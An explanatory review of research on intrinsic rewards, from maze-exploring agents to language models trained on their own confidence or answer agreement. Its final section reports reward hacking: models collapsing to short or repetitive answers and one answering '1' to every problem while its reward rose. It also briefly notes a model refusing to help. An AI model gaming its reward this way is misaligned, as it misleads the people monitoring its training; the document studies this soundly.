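In Maze, the explorers earned more than 90% of what a hand-written wall follower would earn and visited every reachable part of the maze in about 70% of cases, so their small gap there doesn't seem to come from aimless wandering. In Jumper, they reached only about 60% of the estimated maximum, though that maximum may include unreachable places.

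The explorers also differed from the reward-trained agents in having memory. This is unlikely to explain the result, because adding memory to the reward-trained agents in Maze raised their training score from 9.1 to 9.5 but lowered their score on new mazes from 5.6 to 5.4.

A more serious problem is that the two rewards train different tasks, and covering a maze may be a task with a simple rule that works in any maze. The gap under extrinsic reward also varies widely by game, from about 8% for BossFight to 67% for BigFish, as implied by the same paper's scores, so extrinsic reward can produce a gap as small as the explorers' gap in Jumper. The experiment did not include an agent given extrinsic reward for coverage, such as a cleaning robot that earns a point for every tile it sweeps. Such an agent would learn much the same behaviour as an explorer, and if its gap was also small, the benefit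 would come from rewarding coverage, whatever the reward's source.

### From exploring to solving

An explorer that generalises well still doesn't solve mazes. In Maze, reaching the goal ends the episode and cuts off further reward, so explorers trained without a task learned to avoid the goal. By contrast, a rule for ending episodes had helped DIAYN's simulated bodies stay upright.

Zisselman and colleagues therefore combined exploration with extrinsic reward in a method called ExpGen.

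1. Train one explorer on the exploration reward.
2. Train ten other agents on the extrinsic reward.
3. In a new maze, have all ten choose an action at each step. If at least six agree, take that action.
4. If they disagree, let the explorer act for a small random number of steps, then consult the ten again.

Agreement is informative because if ten agents guessed independently among four directions, six or more would agree only about 8% of the time. But these agents trained on the same 200 mazes, so they can also make the same mistake. The random number of steps stops the agent from going back and forth forever between a place where the ten agree and one where they don't.

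The table gives the percentage of mazes solved, calculated from the paper's scores. LEEP, the previous best method, also uses several agents but acts more or less at random when they disagree.

| Method | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91% | 56% |
| Ten agents, random actions when they disagree | 93% | 62% |
| LEEP | 94% | 66% |
| ExpGen | 96% | 83% |

All four methods solved more than 90% of the training mazes, so they differ mainly in how they handle new ones. Replacing ExpGen's explorer with random actions lowered its success rate by about 20 percentage points. Both versions had ten reward-trained agents, so the comparison isolates the explorer's skill well. The drop is good evidence that a skill learned from intrinsic reward can be useful in an unfamiliar environment.

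The extra training for ExpGen's eleven networks is unlikely to explain its success. Zisselman and colleagues trained a leading method, IDAAC, for 100 million steps on Maze and Jumper, and its scores on new levels stopped improving at about 25 million. They also trained a single agent on a weighted sum of both rewards. The best version put 10% of the weight on exploration and did better than extrinsic reward alone, but not as well as ExpGen.

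ExpGen also solved 74% of unseen Heist levels, while PPO solved 24%. But it scored lower than PPO in Plunder (5.5 against 7.8) and lower than IDAAC in BigFish (6.0 against 18.5). IDAAC learns to ignore irrelevant features, which helps more when new levels differ mostly in appearance than when they require a new route. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that, outside a game, one wrong action while exploring an unfamiliar place may be disastrous.

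### Variety of experience as the rival explanation

Both kinds of agent trained on the same 200 levels, but they saw different parts of them. An agent that earns points at the goal soon settles on a route and then sees little else, while an agent that explores keeps seeing every corridor. Perhaps this variety makes skills general, regardless of the source of the reward. If so, an agent trained on extrinsic reward should generalise about as well if its experience is equally varied.

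Jiang and colleagues illustrate the idea with BigFish, a game in which the player eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. Suppose the small fish in a training level is always above the player. An agent that goes straight for it learns to swim up, and never meets a case where swimming up and avoiding the big fish require different moves. In a new level with a big fish above, it swims up and dies. An agent that has explored will have met big fish from several directions, so it is more likely to have learned the general rule of avoiding them.

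They tested this in a 5 × 5 grid. The agent always started in one corner during training and earned 2 points for reaching another corner, less 0.04 for each step. In the test it started from a corner it had not started from before. One version of the agent explored by acting at random some of the time. The other chose the action with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln t / N),

where Q is the action's estimated value, t is the number of steps so far, N is how often the agent has tried that action in that square, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training corner. Only the one with the bonus reliably took the best route from the new corner. Random exploration did much worse even at its best setting, which was to act at random 90% of the time.

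The learner stored a separate value for each action in each square, so it couldn't apply what it had learned in one square to another. It did well from the new corner because it had already practised there. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explore-Go* that "generalisation" may be the wrong word for this, because an agent could succeed by memorising every place it can reach. A new ProcGen level, however, contains scenes that an agent could never find by exploring the training levels.

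The bonus in the formula also looks a lot like an intrinsic reward, but it affects only which action the agent tries. The agent learns its values from extrinsic reward alone. If this kind of agent succeeded, that would suggest that intrinsic motivation helps because of the experience it leads the agent to gather, and that the skills themselves can be learned from extrinsic reward.

### Wider exploration on ProcGen

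For ProcGen, Jiang and colleagues built EDE, which trains five networks to estimate the value of each action and favours actions they disagree on. Across the 16 games, its median score on unseen levels was almost three times that of a similar program with ordinary random exploration. EDE ignores uncertainty that more experience can't reduce, such as not knowing which level the agent is in. A version that also sought out this uncertainty did far worse, much as agents rewarded for prediction error got stuck at the noisy TV.

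The averages hide large differences between games, as these scores show.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, unseen | EDE, training | EDE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

BigFish fits the variety explanation very well. The gap was 60% for PPO and 20% for EDE, which trained on the same kind of extrinsic reward. Jumper and Heist fit it badly, because EDE learned the training levels at least as well as PPO but did no better on new ones. In Miner, EDE barely learned the training levels, and its score of 0.7 on unseen levels was below the 1.17 that Keshari got from random actions, so we can infer little about generalisation from that game.

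EDE also learns differently from PPO. It picks actions by estimated value, and Jiang and colleagues say that programs of this type still struggle with games that need long-range planning, including Maze, Heist and Miner. The comparison therefore can't show whether wider exploration would have helped PPO in those games.

Weltevrede and colleagues came closer to testing that with Explore-Go. A separate explorer acts for a random number of steps at the start of each training episode, and a PPO agent takes over from where the explorer stopped. The PPO agent learns only from extrinsic reward, but it starts from many more places.

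The first test used a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the middle. Each of the four training tasks had its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that always takes the shortest route can choose its moves from the colour alone, moving down when the background is one colour and left when it is another. Ordinary PPO solved these tasks almost perfectly but often failed when the background had a new colour. When each episode began with up to eight random moves, the agent met every colour in every arm, so colour no longer indicated the right move. It then did significantly better on new colours. No exploration of the training tasks could have revealed those colours, so the agent must have learned from the variety to ignore colour in general. This is better evidence for the variety explanation than the result from the grid with a new starting corner.

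The results on ProcGen were much weaker. The explorer there trained on random network distillation and acted for up to 200 steps. Scores on unseen levels were not significantly different from ordinary PPO's in 11 of the 16 games, including Maze, Jumper and Miner, where Zisselman and colleagues had compared the gaps most closely. Scores were possibly better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot and possibly worse in Chaser and Ninja.

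That is some evidence against variety as a complete explanation. But Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their explorer didn't explore very well. They point out that in the three games with possible improvements, the scene changes a lot even if the player hardly moves. The PPO agent also had less experience to learn from, because the explorer's steps counted towards the total.

### More levels and more tasks

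Training for longer on the same levels doesn't seem to supply the missing variety. Keshari trained Heist agents for 25 million steps instead of 8 million, and also changed how many copies of the game ran at once. The agents' score on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, but their score on unseen levels stayed at about 3, close to random play.

Adding levels should be more effective. An agent trained on 200 mazes can learn to recognise each one and recall a route, but if every episode has a new maze, only a general way of finding the goal earns any reward. As Jiang and colleagues put it, an agent with infinitely many training environments only has to learn good policies for them efficiently. Both explanations predict that adding levels will help, since it makes memorising less useful and experience more varied. A smaller gap after training on more levels therefore wouldn't favour either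 explanation, but it would mean that the explorers' advantage matters most when training environments are scarce.

DeepMind has gone furthest in this direction by training agents on extrinsic rewards across very many generated tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* described this work in 2021, and a further project followed in 2023. Jiang and colleagues class the 2021 work as curriculum learning, in which the choice of training tasks changes as the agent improves. Like the courier robot, such an agent can learn general skills without any intrinsic reward, but it needs a supply of tasks, each with a reward that somebody has specified or written a program to generate. An intrinsic reward avoids that work, which is an advantage even if the resulting skills are no more general.

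### What would separate the explanations

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations, though one may exist. Keshari's study improves the measurement of generalisation gaps in ProcGen but covers only agents trained on extrinsic reward.

Such an experiment could use the same 200 mazes and give every agent the same learning program, memory unit and number of steps. One agent would train on the exploration reward. Another would earn a point for reaching a goal that moved to a random place in every episode, so it too had to visit the whole maze. A third would have a fixed goal in each maze. Before the test, the experimenters would check that the first two agents had covered the training mazes about equally.

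The experimenters would then train all three agents for the same short period to reach goals in new mazes, and compare their scores on that task. If the agent with the moving goal did as well as the explorer, and both did better than the agent with fixed goals, variety would be enough to explain the advantage. If the explorer did better than the agent with the moving goal after equally varied practice, that would be evidence that the exploration reward itself makes skills more general.

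## 2025 to 2026: whether language models rewarded for their own confidence transfer better

Zisselman and colleagues' agents began with random weights and learned only from 200 levels of a game. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a huge amount of text, much of it about mathematics and programming, so it may already have skills it did not learn from reward. In 2025 researchers began rewarding such models for their own confidence. In one early result, after training on mathematics problems, a model rewarded for confidence wrote better programs than one rewarded for correct answers, as the claim about intrinsic reward predicts.

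The terms used for the corridor robot also apply to language models. The state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model, which gives a probability to every token it might add. Researchers train the model on one domain, such as mathematics, and test it on another, such as programming. This changes both the kind of problem and what counts as success, so it combines the two kinds of transfer.

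### Rewards for being right and rewards for being sure

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives a reward when a checker confirms its answer. The checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, or runs the model's program on test cases. This reward is extrinsic, and somebody has to supply the solutions or tests for every new domain.

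The usual training method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. Each answer gets a reward r.
3. The program compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating its advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from where it started.

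If one answer in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning from internal feedback, or RLIF, keeps this procedure but calculates r from the model's own outputs. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, introduced a version called Intuitor, whose only reward is self-certainty. This is the average, over all the tokens in an answer, of

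KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × pⱼ),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. The further the model's probabilities are from uniform, the higher the reward.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the formula gives

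−¼ (ln 2.8 + 3 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.43.

With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty is about 2.08. Neither result depends on whether the favoured token is right. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) warns that rewarding self-certainty alone may therefore reinforce confident mistakes. The reward also has no upper limit. With probabilities of 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, it rises to about 3.80.

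If four answers have self-certainties of 20, 21, 22 and 25, their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The model learns from this group even if all four answers are wrong. Self-certainty therefore gives it more to learn from than a reward of 0 or 1 does, but when every answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the one it was most confident in.

### From mathematics to code

Zhao and colleagues ran their main test on Qwen2.5-3B, an openly available model with about three billion weights. They trained copies of it on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with seven answers per problem and the same settings for each reward. They rewarded one copy for correct answers, another for self-certainty, and a third for final answers that matched the most common of the seven. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

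| Test | Before training | Correct answers | Agreement | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, writing programs | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many subjects | 37.7 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.9 |

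Rewarding self-certainty produced slightly lower scores in mathematics than rewarding correct answers, and much higher scores on both code tests. It didn't improve scores on MMLU-Pro, while rewarding correct answers improved them a little. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, self-certainty did better on LiveCodeBench (9.9% against 5.6%) but worse on CRUXEval (29.6% against 32.8%).

The reward in the agreement column is also internal, because computing it requires no correct answers. Yet the model trained on agreement did no better at writing programs than the one trained on correct answers, and it did worse at predicting what programs would output. Being internal is evidently not enough to make a reward transfer to code, so any explanation has to involve something more specific to self-certainty.

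### Whether scoring the whole answer explains the gain

Correctness and agreement depend only on the final answer, whereas self-certainty depends on every token leading to it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding self-certainty therefore encourages the model to write reasoning that it can itself follow, which is useful in any domain.

Their models' outputs fit this account. On CRUXEval, the prompt specifies a fixed format for reasoning, but the model trained on self-certainty often reasoned freely before filling it in. It also tended to explain its approach before writing a program, while the model trained on correct answers usually wrote the code immediately.

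GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whichever reward it uses. Self-certainty gives the whole answer a single score, which doesn't show which steps were good. A bad step in a long answer therefore gets the same advantage as the good ones.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to attempt the question. In one of the paper's examples, the model trained on correct answers returned the blank template it had been asked to fill in, and on another problem it refused to help. On one problem, the model trained on self-certainty also returned the blank template after 10 and 20 training steps, but it wrote a faulty program after 30 steps and a correct one after 40. Before training, a model with seven billion weights scored 2.6% on LiveCodeBench, while the three-billion model scored 9.3%. The larger model is unlikely to know less about programming, so low scores on this test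 probably reflect the form of the answers as well as coding skill.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found something similar in mathematics. They trained models on the same 7,500 problems with self-certainty and two related rewards. Scores generally rose for about 20 steps, mainly because the models got better at following instructions, while their reasoning improved only slightly. Following instructions is a skill that transfers, but it is much more modest than general reasoning, and a few examples of correctly completed templates might teach it just as well.

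Zhao and colleagues found similar evidence when they used self-certainty to train a copy of the three-billion-parameter model on programming problems instead of mathematics. It scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same as the copy trained on mathematics, and 41.1% on CRUXEval, where the mathematics copy scored 41.6%. The programming run was shorter and used different settings, so this isn't a clean comparison. But if training on mathematics or code leads to similar coding scores, the model is probably learning a general habit of answering.

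The whole-answer explanation can also be tested with an extrinsic reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-weight model, on 5,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for correct final answers and another for the score that a separate model, trained on human preferences, gave its whole response. These are the percentages of programming problems each version solved on two easier tests.

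| Test | Before training | Correct final answer | Whole response scored by a preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| MBPP | 44.1 | 61.1 | 57.6 |

Scoring the whole response with a preference model did not improve transfer to code. The preference model measures different qualities from self-certainty, so Zhao and colleagues could still be right about their own reward. But the results in the table are hard to reconcile with the general idea that a reward transfers better because it covers the whole answer.

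Rewarding a model for correct final answers in mathematics raised its HumanEval score by 24 points, although the training problems contained almost no programming. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of the argument for intrinsic reward, that a policy trained on one reward keeps only what it needed to earn that reward. The older experiments started with an untrained network and gave the agent a single reward. A pretrained model already has skills that its new reward doesn't measure, and training on that reward evidently doesn't have to erase them.

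### Repeating the comparison

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on other models. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) independently repeated two of the comparisons. All the models in the next table trained on MATH. Each pair of figures shows a model's score after it was rewarded for correct answers, then after it was rewarded for self-certainty.

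| Model | Study | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Zhao | 8.5 / 15.3 | 34.1 / 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Wen | 12.3 / 14.9 | 33.0 / 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhao | 20.0 / 19.0 | 53.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wen | 7.4 / 19.8 | 55.5 / 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Zhao | 29.6 / 30.0 | 52.0 / 56.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Zhao | 12.7 / 13.4 | 26.6 / 29.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | Zhao | 2.8 / 2.8 | 21.8 / 21.5 |

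Self-certainty comes out ahead more often than not, and chance is an unlikely explanation because an independent group found the same direction. The size of the advantage is less certain. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the two studies report similar programming scores for self-certainty (19.0% and 19.8%), but their scores for training on correct answers with GRPO differ by almost 13 points. Zhao and colleagues had simplified the prompt and changed other settings for that model because their original recipe made training collapse. Wen and colleagues' large gap may therefore reflect a poor GRPO run more than an unusually good skill learned from confidence.

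The last two models in the table had already been tuned to follow instructions, and they show almost no gap in writing programs. We would expect this if self-certainty mostly helps an untuned model give a proper answer.

Wen and colleagues also found that training the three-billion-parameter model on self-certainty lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 36.9% to 24.5%, while training on correct answers raised it to 38.2%. Zhao and colleagues had found no such fall. Because MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, a drop this large counts against the claim that confidence produces broader skills, even though it appears in only one of the two studies.

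The advantage in writing programs also depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Zhao and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model, the LiveCodeBench score rose to 15.3% with a penalty weight of 0.005 but fell below its starting level, to 8.1%, with no penalty. The CRUXEval score was much less sensitive, at 39.0% without the penalty. So part of the transfer to programming comes from keeping abilities the model already had. The paper doesn't report a similar search over penalties for GRPO, which might also have benefited from one.

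Wen and colleagues' own method, VIGOR, is another internal reward that scores whole answers. It favours the answers that would change the model's weights least if the model were trained on them. After training on mathematics with VIGOR, the smaller model scored 15.9% on LiveCodeBench and the larger model 24.5%, slightly better than with self-certainty. This gives the whole-answer explanation some support, at least for internal rewards.

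### From code to mathematics

If rewarding confidence teaches a general way of reasoning, training on code should also improve mathematics. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 6,753 programming problems and tested them on both subjects. The results were mostly negative, and they are more persuasive because Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, who worked on the study, had also worked on Intuitor.

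They compared rewarding correct answers with rewarding four measures of confidence: self-certainty, two measures based on entropy, and probability disparity, which is the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely next tokens. (Their expanded formula for self-certainty has the wrong sign and would reward uncertainty, but this is presumably a misprint, since certainty rose during training.) The main model had 1.5 billion weights and had already trained on 800,000 worked examples of reasoning.

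The mathematics results come from the 30 problems of AIME24, a 2024 American competition. Between training steps 80 and 105, the pass@32 score of the model trained on probability disparity, meaning the share of problems it solved in at least one of 32 attempts, fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. Over the same steps, the model trained on correct answers stayed at around 28% on single attempts, and the accuracy of its majority vote over 32 attempts rose from 76.7% to 80.0%.

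The two pairs of figures are not directly comparable, because one counts any success in 32 attempts and the other counts majority votes. With 30 problems, the fall is five problems and the improvement is one. The fall also came after the confidence-trained models had begun to collapse into very short answers, so it reflects training for too long as much as a failure to transfer. In a separate run, a model trained on only 279 programming problems with one of the entropy rewards reached about 80% pass@32 on AIME24 by step 50, then also declined.

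When Jin and colleagues allowed longer answers during training, a model rewarded at random solved 27.5% of AIME24 problems on single attempts, compared with 29.8% for the model trained on correct answers. All four confidence rewards did worse than random reward in mathematics. The best of them also did slightly worse at writing programs, scoring 14.5% on LiveCodeBench against 15.2% for random reward. In this model, training on confidence damaged skills that training on random rewards would have preserved. Random reward isn't always harmless, though, and it badly degraded Zhao and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model.

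Model size and prior training seem to matter a great deal. When Qwen3-4B was trained on coding, the model rewarded for self-certainty scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for the model rewarded for correct answers. The two were nearly level on a newer version. In mathematics, which neither model had trained on, the model rewarded for correct answers was slightly ahead, by 64.7% to 62.9% on AIME24 and 52.5% to 52.1% on AIME25. The model rewarded for self-certainty therefore did best, relative to the other, in coding, the domain it had trained on, which is the opposite of the pattern in Zhao and colleagues' main test and of what the claim predicts.

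The two groups also got different results when they used confidence as a warm-up. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on self-certainty for one pass through the mathematics problems and then on correct answers for another. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, against 64.4% after two passes with correct answers. The difference is 14 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Jin and colleagues found no significant benefit on code. Their model that switched after 50 steps of self-certainty reached 15.1%, compared with 15.4% for one trained on correct answers from the start, and switching later gave worse results. A warm-up that achieves the same score could still reduce the number of tests people have to write, but this is different from building skills that speed up later learning, as practice did for SMILe in its two rooms.

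### Making better use of what the model already knows

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that would explain much of this. They argue that all intrinsic rewards of this kind, including agreement, "sharpen" the model, meaning they strengthen preferences it already had.

Take a model that gives three possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the reward for each answer is the logarithm of its starting probability, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1. The best policy then squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the first answer is correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 78%. If the second is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 20%. (The numbers are invented, and self-certainty uses a more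 complicated formula, but the effect is similar.)

Sharpening therefore helps where the answers the model is confident in tend to be correct. In the corridor example, the robot would already know the way to all five rooms but often hesitate at the doors, and sharpening would teach it to go through. It would get better at reaching every room without learning a new route. Training on mathematics could improve a language model's code in the same way, because the model had already learned about both from text and the reward made it more decisive in both.

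If this is right, the breadth comes from pretraining, and rewarding confidence only makes it easier to use. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that an untuned Llama model's accuracy in mathematics stayed close to zero when they trained it on self-certainty. They think the model started with too little ability for the training to improve, probably because the chat format was new to it. Zhang and colleagues likewise found little improvement in models already tuned to follow instructions, which have less uncertainty left to remove.

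Sharpening may also explain some of the effect of rewarding correct answers (RLVR). Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that RLVR makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt, but not more likely to be right at least once in many attempts. Yin and colleagues, however, found improvement at every number of attempts up to 32. Whether RLVR teaches new skills is still disputed, but it does lower the probability of an answer when that answer is wrong, which a reward for self-certainty has no way of doing.

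*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that falls between the two. The model reasons about a question, then the method replaces its final answer with a known correct one and measures the probability the model assigns to it. The reward is how much the reasoning raises that probability. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is 0.4. The model is still scored on its own probabilities, but it can't earn more reward by becoming more certain of a wrong answer.

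Yu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on 77,000 questions that excluded mathematics. Its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 63.0% to 78.0%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary RLVR. This is strong transfer to a domain left out of training, and it came from a reward that depends on outside answers. The small difference between the two methods suggests that replacing the checker with the model's own probabilities had little effect on transfer.

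### Whether confidence is a kind of curiosity

Self-certainty counts as an intrinsic reward under the definition used for the corridor robot, because a program computes it from the model's own predictions and it specifies no task. It also passes Oudeyer and Kaplan's test, since the same formula would work on any sequence of tokens, whatever they meant. Zhao and colleagues cite Oudeyer and Kaplan's work when they describe improvement through intrinsic mechanisms.

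Rewarding a language model for self-certainty is almost the opposite of rewarding curiosity. The model earns more when it is more confident about what to write next, whereas Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent earned reward when its predictions were wrong, which encouraged it to explore new places.

Of the earlier agents, Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker is the closest to a language model rewarded for its own confidence. It used its delusion box to show itself observations that were trivial to predict, but its predictions still had to match what it observed next. A language model writing an answer chooses the next token itself, so no observation can prove it wrong.

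He and colleagues point out that confidence has also served as a reward for discovering skills in robots, and cite Eysenbach and colleagues' DIAYN. DIAYN rewards certainty about *which* skill is running, and that certainty is possible only if the skills differ. Self-certainty has no such reward for variety, so a model that gave the same confident answer to every question could score very well.

In the mazes, varied experience was the main rival explanation for the explorers' success. It cannot explain any advantage in transfer for Zhao and colleagues' models, which all worked on the same 7,500 problems and got no reward for seeking out new ones. The result may therefore be good evidence for confidence as a training signal but very weak evidence on whether curious agents learn more general skills.

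### Language models that look for something to learn

Some methods for language models are closer to curiosity. In R-Zero, as He and colleagues describe it, one model sets problems and another solves them. The setter gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and loses reward for repeating itself. This pushes the setter towards problems at the edge of what the solver can do, much as rewarding a robot for learning progress does. But the solver may be uncertain because a question is badly written, which would be this method's version of the noisy TV.

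In R-Zero, a reward resembling curiosity determines which problems the solver practises, but the solver is rewarded for consistency among its own answers. Most of its answers to a problem can agree and still be wrong. Surprise also determined what the playroom agent practised, but that agent learned from whether the light actually came on.

Other designs check the model against something outside it. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes a model that sets its own tasks, aiming to learn as much as possible from them, while a program runs its code to check both the tasks and the solutions. He and colleagues describe RLP, which rewards a model for reasoning that helps it predict the next token in ordinary text. This looks a lot like Schmidhuber's reward for improvement, except that the prediction improves because the model has reasoned first. He and colleagues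 class the reward as external because the text determines which token is correct.

These would be better than self-certainty for testing the original claim. One model could train on problems chosen for what it might learn from them, and another on the same number of equally varied problems chosen by people. The same checker would be used for both. Any difference in their performance on a new domain would then be due to how the problems were chosen.

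Evidence is thinner for agents that act over many steps, such as finding information or repairing a large program. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2026 experiment on models that learned to look for and use information while solving mathematics problems. They improved by 1.7 percentage points on a test of finding information and by 2.3 on a test of learning from supplied material. Models trained with fixed material did worse than the untrained model on the information-finding test. The experiment compared ways of getting information, so it doesn't show whether an intrinsic reward would have transferred better. Jin and colleagues see long programming tasks as a natural use for internal rewards, because complete tests are rare there. However, they describe the research on such agents as limited, and they tested only short, self-contained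 programs.

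## 2025 to 2026: how language models exploit rewards they give themselves

A model's confidence can stand in for missing tests only while its most confident answers tend to be correct. Training on confidence weakens this connection because the model being trained also produces the confidence score. It can increase its reward by writing better programs or by writing whatever it can most easily be confident about.

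### Answers that shrink

Jin and colleagues recorded how their 1.5-billion-parameter model changed as they trained it on programming problems, with each of their four confidence rewards and with a reward for programs that passed tests.

| Measure | Early in training | Four confidence rewards, step 100 | Passing tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
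| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Density of reasoning tokens | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Trajectory entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's choice of tokens. By training step 100, the models rewarded for confidence were writing short, more repetitive answers with little reasoning, and their confidence in those answers was much higher.

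The models that rewarded themselves scored well at first. The one rewarded for low token entropy, one of the four measures, reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench by step 30, whereas the model rewarded for passing tests was at 15.4% at step 100. The model rewarded for self-certainty peaked at 15.2% around step 50, but by step 200 it had fallen to 9.3%, with answers of about 600 tokens.

Jin and colleagues blame the incentive, because short answers get higher confidence scores however hard the problem is. This could happen because self-certainty is an average over tokens. If, to use invented numbers, a routine token scores 25 and a token where the model has to choose what to try next scores 10, an answer with a larger share of these choices gets a lower average.

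1. The model writes two answers to a problem. One has 100 tokens, including 20 choices, because it tries an idea, drops it and tries another. The other has 20 tokens and only one choice.
2. The long answer averages (80 × 25 + 20 × 10)/100 = 22. The short one averages (19 × 25 + 10)/20 = 24.25.
3. GRPO compares them and gives the short answer an advantage of 1 and the long one −1, whichever program works.
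4. Training makes the short answer more likely, so the model is even surer of it next time.
5. Later groups contain mostly short answers, and the most confident of those wins. If somebody now starts rewarding programs that work, there are few long attempts left to reward.

The formula can also favour long answers. If the model followed its 100-token answer with 900 tokens of repetition that scored 30 each, the average would be (2,200 + 27,000)/1,000 = 29.2, higher than either answer's average. This seems to happen in practice. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues describe runs in which three of the four rewards ended with almost no entropy and answers of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. That is hard to reconcile with the short answers they report at step 100 under what appear to be the same settings. Wen and colleagues also saw a seven-billion-weight model's answers get longer under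 self-certainty while its accuracy gradually fell. The collapse is therefore probably better described as a loss of variety, which can leave answers either very short or very long.

Confidence also becomes a less reliable sign of correctness. Jin and colleagues had their models write eight answers to each problem at training step 105 and compared the confidence of correct and incorrect answers. In the model rewarded for passing tests, correct answers tended to have higher confidence. Self-certainty training raised confidence in both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them shrank. Wen and colleagues found that when self-certainty was the reward, the two highest-reward answers out of eight became less accurate late in training.

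Collapse may not be inevitable. Qwen3-4B, the model that did better at coding when rewarded for self-certainty than for passing tests, kept giving comparatively long answers and held its advantage until training stopped at step 105. Jin and colleagues credit the model's greater capacity. But a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in code collapsed much as the smallest model did, so size can't be the whole explanation.

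### The same answer to every question

Rewarding agreement looks safer, since many separate attempts at a problem have to reach the same result. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and gave every attempt that matched it a reward of 1.

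This worked about as well as training on real answers when the problems came from MATH or old AIME competitions. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model's scores on unseen problems rose just as quickly at first. They peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on real answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The reward suddenly rose as the scores fell, so an engineer watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

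Suppose 40% of the model's attempts at a problem give the answer 12, which is wrong, 35% give 15, which is right, and the rest give various other answers. In a large group of attempts, 12 wins the vote and the average reward is 0.4. Training makes 12 more common until every attempt gives it and the average reward reaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

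The proof concerns one problem at a time, so it would allow a different answer to each. But after 1,200 steps on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model answered 1 to every problem, along with a string of incoherent tokens. This earns no more reward than settling on a separate answer for each problem, but it is easier to learn because the model no longer has to work anything out. Shafayat and colleagues expected this sort of collapse when giving a fixed answer is easier than solving the task, and it did come sooner on harder problems.

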